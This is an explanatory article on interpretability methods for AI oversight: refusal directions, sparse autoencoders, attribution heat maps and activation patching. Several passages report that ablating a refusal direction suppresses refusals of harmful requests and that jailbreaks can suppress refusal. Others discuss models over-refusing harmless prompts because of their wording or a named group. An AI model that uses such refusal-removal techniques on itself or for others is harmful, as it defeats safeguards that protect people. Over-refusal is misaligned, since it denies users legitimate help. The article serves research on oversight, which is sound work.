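# Localisation and identification: what oversight tools must tell us about an AI model

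## Two questions about a model: where and what

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Developers design the training process, but a language model learns its own way of producing text, stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers, auditors and regulators therefore need tools for examining the inside of a model. Such tools can answer two different questions: which inputs, internal parts or training examples a behaviour depends on (localisation), and what those things represent or compute (identification).

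Suppose a chatbot refuses a user's request, and an engineer finds that switching off one internal component makes the model comply. This may be enough to stop the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the model refused. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example of this gap in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of research on model internals. The cause might be toxicity, or something that often accompanies toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group, or something nobody thought of. A model that refuses because of toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new requests than one that refuses at the mention of a group. The second model will reject harmless questions about that group, and it may let through abuse that names nobody.

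Models refuse some safe prompts because the wording looks unsafe, as several benchmarks cited in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) show. The paper scores every word in the vocabulary by how far that word shifts the model's internal state towards refusal, then checks the ranking against the model's actual behaviour.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models use the transformer architecture, which is a stack of layers. At every token position a running list of numbers, the residual stream, passes up through the stack. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at one position. Both add their output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding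 AI from the Inside*, write one layer like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Every part adds to the stream, so an activation equals the starting numbers plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Researchers can therefore delete or replace one head's contribution, although this also changes what the later layers compute.

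Each number in the list is a neuron. Neurons are poor units of explanation because the same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a fixed weighted combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap a little. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with several unrelated roles can also arise when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

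In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by averaging a model's activations over prompts it refuses and subtracting the average over matched prompts it answers. Two interventions test whether this direction affects refusal. Ablation removes a part's contribution, in this case the component of the activation along the direction. Steering adds the direction to the activation or subtracts it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, ablating the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones.

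Later, as *Minionese* recounts, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness, at the instruction itself, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training) suppressed refusal but left the model's internal signal of harmfulness in place. Anyone who had labelled the refusal direction "the model's sense of harm" would have misidentified what it represents, despite locating it correctly.

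### How a sparse autoencoder works

Subtracting averages only helps a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without such a list. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations from one location in the model. An encoder E turns each activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises the average of

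‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The other term adds up the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Penalising the number of non-zero entries would be more direct, but that number stays the same under almost any small change, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

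The SAE can lower a penalty on the summed sizes of z's entries without making z sparser, by shrinking every entry and lengthening the decoder's vectors to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of those vectors at one. The penalty still shrinks entries that should be large. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

Each entry of z has its own direction in the decoder, and researchers call either the direction or the entry a feature. The SAE represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training does not label these features, so a person or a program has to collect the texts on which each one is most active and work out what they have in common. The training objective also does not reward features for affecting behaviour, so Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational. An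 SAE proposes units of analysis, but researchers still have to answer both the "where" and the "what" question for each unit.

### The pair (S, τ)

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formalise the two questions by writing an explanation of a network's behaviour as a pair (S, τ). S is a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output and is responsible for the behaviour. τ (tau) is a mapping from activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm that a person can follow. If a variable corresponds to n neurons and can take the values f₀ to fₘ, τ maps the activations of those neurons to one of these values. Every value must be reachable. The mapping must also be consistent, which means that running the network one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first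 and then running the algorithm one step.

Localisation is the search for S. For oversight, S can often be any set of parts that alters the behaviour when changed, such as a single attention head or direction, rather than a full circuit. The same idea extends to a set of input words or training examples. Identification is the search for τ, a mapping from the states of S to the values of a concept, such as "toxic" and "not toxic".

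A researcher can measure how much S matters without having any τ. Mueller and colleagues describe the standard quantity, the indirect effect, which is some measure of the output in a normal run minus the same measure in a run where the experimenter has set S to a different value. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 normally and 0.2 after the change, the indirect effect is 0.7. That number would be the same whether S responds to toxicity or to the name of a group.

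Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that shows S and τ together. It receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are at zero when the items are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. So S is this pair of neurons, and τ returns "same" if their activations are equal and "different" if they are not. Neither neuron alone represents whether the items match. The first, for example, is at zero both when they match and when x₂ is larger.

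The authors built this network by hand. In a network that learned the same task by training, researchers found no groups of neurons with these roles until they rotated the space of activations in a hidden layer and looked along the new axes.

Identification is easily confused with identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions fix its parameters uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues borrow the term for the case in which exactly one explanation meets a given standard. Identification means finding a mapping τ, and an investigator can find one even when rival mappings pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues found a great deal of this non-uniqueness in networks small enough for them to list the candidates.

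An investigator may have either kind of knowledge without the other. The table compares the refusing model with a household puzzle, a heating system that starts up at night.

| What the investigator knows | The heating | The refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | It starts at night, and nobody knows which device triggers it or why. | The model refused, and there is nothing further to go on. |
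| Where only | Unplugging a grey box stops it. The box could hold a clock or a thermometer. | Ablating one component stops the refusal. The component could respond to toxicity or to the mention of a group. |
| What only | The heating follows the outdoor temperature, but nobody has found the sensor. | Rewording the request shows that refusals follow the mention of a group, but nobody has found the component. |
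| Both | The grey box holds an outdoor thermometer. | The component's state shows whether the text mentions the group, and changing that state changes the refusal. |

Knowing only which component produces a behaviour is often useful, because disabling it can stop the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues list "localization and editing" as a research goal in its own right, one that doesn't require understanding the parts. However, Barez and colleagues warn that large models often hold the same information in many places, so a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism.

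Knowing the "what" without the "where" fits the formalism less neatly. τ is a function on the states of S, so strictly it is undefined until S is specified. Until then, the investigator has only a candidate concept or algorithm with no known place in the network.

### What it takes for a part to represent something

A τ is easy to propose. If a component's states correlate with toxicity, someone can label them "toxic" and "not toxic", but the labels may still be wrong.

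Philosophers of mind, who have worked on this problem for decades, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, shows that the field uses "feature" for both, sometimes meaning the fur in a picture and sometimes the part of the network that responds to fur. An SAE feature is a vehicle, so finding one does not settle what it represents.

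Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a vehicle has a given content, and a test for each. In one example, she imagines that the language model BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. For this suggestion to be an explanation and not just a story, the following should hold.

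- Information: the activations carry information about the word's part of speech. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the part of speech from the activations, and checks it on sentences it has not seen.
- Use: the model uses that information for the task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else in the activation alone, and look for the expected kind of damage.
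- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong. The test is to push the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun". If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

In the test for use, the intervention must cause the expected kind of damage. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it relies on information about singular and plural, erasing that information should move the split towards 50–50. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the answer worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses information about singular and plural, because the intervention more likely disturbed something else.

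Harding offers these tests as ideals. Real experiments satisfy them to a degree, because nobody can hold every other property of the text fixed or check every way later layers might decode the information.

Brains, like language models, can contain information that they don't use. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, argues that if a decoder could extract information from one brain area but that information never reaches the rest of the system, it plays no part in producing behaviour.

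Misrepresentation is the disputed criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that a test for representation need not include it because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task, which makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for specifying when a model has beliefs.

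Geiger and colleagues raise a more awkward difficulty about saying that a network has made an error. When a network treats one unequal pair as equal, it seems natural to say that it misrepresents the pair. Saying so requires us to prefer a simpler description of the network over a slightly odder algorithm that counts that one pair as equal and fits the network perfectly.

The same problem arises in practice when the refusing model turns down a harmless question that names a demographic group. If the right τ for the component is "toxic or not", the component is in the wrong state, and the model has misapplied a sensible rule. If the right τ is "mentions the group or not", the component is in the right state, but the rule itself is bad. The component and the refusal are the same in both cases, but the first calls for better detection of toxicity, while in the second the rule needs to be removed.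 The possibility of error therefore matters for oversight, whatever its standing in philosophy. Comparing toxic requests that name no group with harmless requests that name one would help to distinguish the two cases.

### Where the distinction comes from

The split between where and what is older than language models. Philosophers of science who study mechanisms describe two steps in explaining a system such as a cell or a brain, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies them to neural networks. Decomposition breaks the system into parts and its behaviour into operations. Localisation then assigns the operations to the parts. This sense of "localisation" is wider than the one defined above, because assigning an operation to a part involves describing some of what the part does. Localising face detection in this wider sense gives S and some of τ, whereas localising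 a refusal in the narrower sense may give only S.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two directions of work. Reverse engineering starts from a network's components and looks for their roles. Researchers take the network apart, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. Concept-based interpretability starts from a role, such as detecting toxicity, and looks for components that fill it. Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction between "where-then-what" and "what-then-where" methods.

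A search that begins with concepts can find only those that somebody thought to include, and networks do not always use them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face) through a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. In the refusal case, an engineer who searches for a toxicity component will probably find something that correlates with toxicity, and may never think to ask about demographic groups. An engineer who starts from the components is not limited to a list of concepts, but still has to work out what each component means.

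## Which parts of the input mattered

An engineer who wants to know why a chatbot refused a request can start by examining the request before looking inside the model. Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are tokens for a language model and pixels for an image classifier. Researchers usually draw the pixel scores over the picture as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Many of the best-known tests of attribution used image classifiers from 2017 to 2022, but the same formulas apply to language models.

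### Computing the scores

Let F(x) be the output in question, such as the probability of a refusal, and let x₁ to xₙ be the numbers that make up the input. In a linear model the output is a sum of coefficients times input values, so each product is the exact contribution of one input. A neural network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly, and gradient-times-input uses it in the same way:

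aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Multiplying an input by its gradient gives a misleading score where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a one-input network, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if x did.

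Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this can be a black picture, and for text a row of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each token. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line between them and 0 for the second half, so the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). Scores from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough.

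Inputs often matter only in combination. Shapley-value methods, which grew out of the theory of sharing the costs or gains of a joint project, account for this. They start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. They do this for every possible order, and an input's score is the average change from switching it.

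Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values and integrated gradients on F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). If x₁ changes from its baseline value to its input value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes too, so x₂ gets the credit. In the reverse order, x₁ gets it. Shapley values average the two orders and give each input a score of ½. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. Because x₁ is the smaller number along that line, it alone determines the output, so it scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Two methods with respectable mathematical foundations can therefore disagree about localisation even for a function as simple as a minimum.

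Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through them in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, approximates the values. The intermediate steps also mix the real input with the baseline, and the result may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

### The head of the Northern Flicker

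Even if the scores are right, they don't show what the model found in the places they highlight. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, demonstrate this with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. Nobody can tell from the map alone whether the classifier used the colour or the shape of these parts, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. Maps for other species don't help much, because they almost always highlight the head or upper body too.

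A slur is both abusive and a mention of a group, so if a model refuses a request and the highest score falls on a slur, the score doesn't show which of these properties led to the refusal.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues propose, extends an older technique that passes a quantity called relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer. Each neuron j hands its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

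Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. An ordinary heat map adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel by every route. CRP keeps only the routes through one channel of a chosen layer, where a channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. This gives each channel its own heat map.

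A channel's number doesn't show which concept it represents, so the method also collects reference images for each channel. Researchers had usually picked the images that activate a channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues pick those in which the channel contributed most to a prediction, because a channel can be very active without the model using it. For the flicker, the reference images suggested channels for red spots and black eyes, which were on the head, and for dots, which were on the torso. The dots were the most relevant feature for this prediction, although the ordinary map had drawn attention to the head.

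The paper describes these names as its authors' subjective readings of the examples, and a few examples can mislead. It also reports a channel in another classifier that responded to a watermark on photographs of safes. Reference images from other classes showed that the same channel responded to similar watermarks on whistles, mops and can openers, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. An engineer who labelled it "watermark detector" and removed it might make the classifier worse at recognising pumas.

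### Starting from the concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, requires the user to name a concept at the start. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the user supplies pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce at one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector. For each picture x of a zebra, the method then computes

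S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation at that layer and h is the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from it. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, stripes mattered for the class "zebra", as expected, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

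Another test of TCAV used a model that grades diabetic eye disease and often graded mild cases one step too high. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to aneurysms, which doctors associate with a more severe grade. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for the mild grade. A heat map might have highlighted the same spots on the retina without showing that the model counted them towards the wrong grade.

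CRP explains one prediction and shows where in the picture each concept appears, but a person has to name the concepts afterwards. TCAV summarises a whole class and begins with a named concept, so it can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. A high TCAV score also doesn't mean that the concept explains most of the behaviour, and even a list of relevant concepts may explain none of it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the extreme case of a model that reports whether an odd number of yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows the value of every feature but one can predict its output no better than by guessing.

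### What people learn from heat maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can tell from a heat map which cue a model used. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, so a network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. The networks' accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly which cue they relied on, and people's answers could be checked against this. Accuracy stayed high for cabs, so the networks relied mainly on the picture for that class.

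Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at heat maps from one of two networks. One network had trained on correct captions and the other on random ones. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. The maps came from integrated gradients or from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

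Yeh and colleagues later described this result as 52% of users, and added that users almost always succeeded when they saw TCAV scores. The original paper compares TCAV scores with the networks' measured accuracy, but does not report a test in which people read the scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heat maps than for TCAV.

Achtibat and colleagues tested a concept-based method, CRP, with human participants. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each method was tested on a separate group of 25 people. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it had one, and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it had none. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map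 from a late layer of the network, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients. The integrated gradients results were close to chance, yet that group reported the highest confidence. All the participants knew which flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than a real audit.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set a harder test, in which people had to learn to predict what a model would do. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people and kept about 240 per task after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps. The utility of a method is people's accuracy after training with its maps, divided by their accuracy after training without maps, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the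 maps made no difference.

One model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
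| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no maps. The maps helped a lot with huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, against 62.9% for those without maps. Once someone notices that the scores fall on snow, they can more or less tell the concept from the location. No method helped with the foxes.

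Colin and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the maps' faithfulness, measured by how far the model's score drops when the highest-scoring pixels are removed, did not predict their usefulness. Neither did their complexity across the three tasks. But the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Knowing that a model relies on the ears is little use without knowing whether it responds to pointed ears or broad ones. This correlation fits the idea that people were missing the "what", but it covers only three tasks, and the study did not test whether supplying the "what" would help with the foxes.

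Fel, who co-wrote the paper, turned the idea into a general hypothesis in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024). He proposed that attribution falls short because it shows only where a model looks, not what it sees there. He also considered whether the fault lies instead with models that don't reason as people do. When he trained vision models to imitate human explanations, their accuracy rose, so both explanations may be partly right. His work on what models see also showed that methods for extracting concepts implicitly rely on attribution to estimate how much each concept matters. Researchers also apply attribution to components inside a model, including SAE features.

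### Whether the scores find the right place

The argument so far has assumed that heat maps correctly show which parts of the input mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and checked whether the heat maps changed. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which destroys any real relationship between picture and label. A map that looks the same in either test cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

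Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that involves no training. The signed scores from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. A person checking the maps by eye could easily miss that the network was broken.

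Defenders replied that the results of the checks depend on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the model's weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. These replies weaken the case against particular methods, but passing the checks only shows that a map depends on the model, not that it ranks the causes correctly.

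*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, no way of reading the scores from a complete and linear attribution method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to changes near the actual input. This result applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

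For a model with one input, completeness forces the input's score to equal F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline, whatever the output does in between. Suppose the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1, then falls steadily to 2 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, the score at x = 2 is +2, even though the output is falling as x increases. If the output instead fell back to 0 at x = 2, the score would be 0, the same as for a model that ignores x. A study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect, but that inference isn't valid in general.

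The gradient of 0 at x = 2, on the flat stretch, correctly describes the effect of a small change, although it was treated earlier as a failure. Integrated gradients instead accounts for how the output came to differ from the baseline. A user has to decide which of these matters before choosing a tool.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can also fail on average with trained models, in experiments on eight standard datasets. Some models, such as linear ones, are exceptions. For all others, they recommend the cruder method of changing the feature of interest many times and running the model on each version. The proof covers continuous inputs, but they say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

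### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Auditors often don't know which feature to change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a meaningless cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved at most 10%.

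When the researchers knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, attribution could detect the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. Its maps also sometimes pointed to a cue the model did not use. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers compared the maps of flawed and normal models on images without it. None of the methods they tested could conclusively detect the flaw, even though the test was easier than a real audit, where a normal copy of the model is rarely available for comparison.

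In the same project, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog classifier. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped participants identify the flawed models if they hadn't been warned about possible cues. For those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

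*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and argues that some types may detect such cues. Even on the more pessimistic results, attribution is clearly useful when an engineer suspects a visible cue. The engineer can collect inputs that contain the cue and compute the scores for the class it should favour.

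### Language models and long transcripts

The choice of method also matters for text. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bastings and others, which found that how well a method exposes a false cue depends on the task, the cue and the dataset. In their survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez and colleagues describe input attribution as scalable and widely used for explaining and debugging models at the token level. They warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They recommend attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but not on its own for explaining the internal computation.

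Attribution is harder for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. A transcript of 10,000 tokens has as many parts as the 100-by-100 picture, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values. An engineer can instead score whole messages, deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model. Twenty messages require twenty reruns, or a few times more if the model's answers vary between runs. But deleting a message may leave a transcript that could never have occurred, such as one with a comment on a search result that is no longer there.

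Much of an agent's transcript is its own writing. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the part of the transcript with the highest score is a plan it wrote earlier to delete that file. The score may be correct, but the engineer still has to find out why the agent wrote the plan.

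## Which internal components mattered

Input attribution can trace a refusal to a word in the request, or a deleted file to a plan in an agent's transcript, but it doesn't show which internal components turned that text into the behaviour. To find them, researchers change a component's activation and measure the effect on the output. The most common method is patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

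### How patching works

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs:

1. Clean run: the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run: the model receives "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. Patched run: the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

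If the output of the patched run shifts towards "Paris", the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

To measure the shift, researchers use logits, the scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the share of the effect restored is

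(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and that patching one MLP layer raises the corrupted run's difference to 2. The share restored is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Logits suit this purpose because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. Probabilities are less regular. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch can score well on the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the example, a patch that wiped out the preference for "Rome" without adding any knowledge of Paris would bring the difference to 0, and the formula would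 count half the effect as restored. Researchers can detect this by looking at the two logits separately.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a component C that depends on two others, A and B, to show that the two tests can give different results.

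| Test | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run (sufficiency) | No effect | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupt A in the clean run (necessity) | The behaviour breaks | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests can miss A and B altogether.

A test for sufficiency can also miss components that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back the answer, because the saved activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. The head is just as necessary, but the test doesn't find it. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), patching shows where a signal starts to affect the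 output, including places that only route or combine signals from elsewhere.

### Attribution patching

Patching every component takes a lot of computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by estimating all the effects at once.

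Let n be a component's activation and L(n) the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one changes the output by L(n_corrupted) − L(n_clean). For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line with the slope it has at n_clean:

L(n_corrupted) − L(n_clean) ≈ (n_corrupted − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n

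Running the model once on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The formula is closely related to gradient-times-input, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. It fails in the same way where the output has levelled off.

Attention often levels off like this, because the weight that a head gives to one token follows an S-shaped curve as the match between the two positions improves. At a match score of 6, for instance, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat. If the corrupted prompt lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12. Extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a fall of only 0.02, so an important component looks irrelevant.

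A different error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct the first error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. For the second, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They then use the scores to choose which components to check with real patching. This removes false positives but doesn't find components that the scores missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect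 could be.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case study of a circuit in a language model, combines localisation with identification. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains.

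An attention head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits or the route into another head's queries. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They started from the output, located a group of heads, worked out what it did, and then searched for the heads that fed it.

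| Heads | Locating them | Establishing what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | Patching their direct route to the logits sharply reduced the preference for "Mary". | They attend mostly to "Mary". If they attend fully to any name, they copy it more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. |
| Four S-Inhibition heads | Patching their route into the Name Movers' queries reduced the preference. | They attend to the second "John". Patching them makes the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". |
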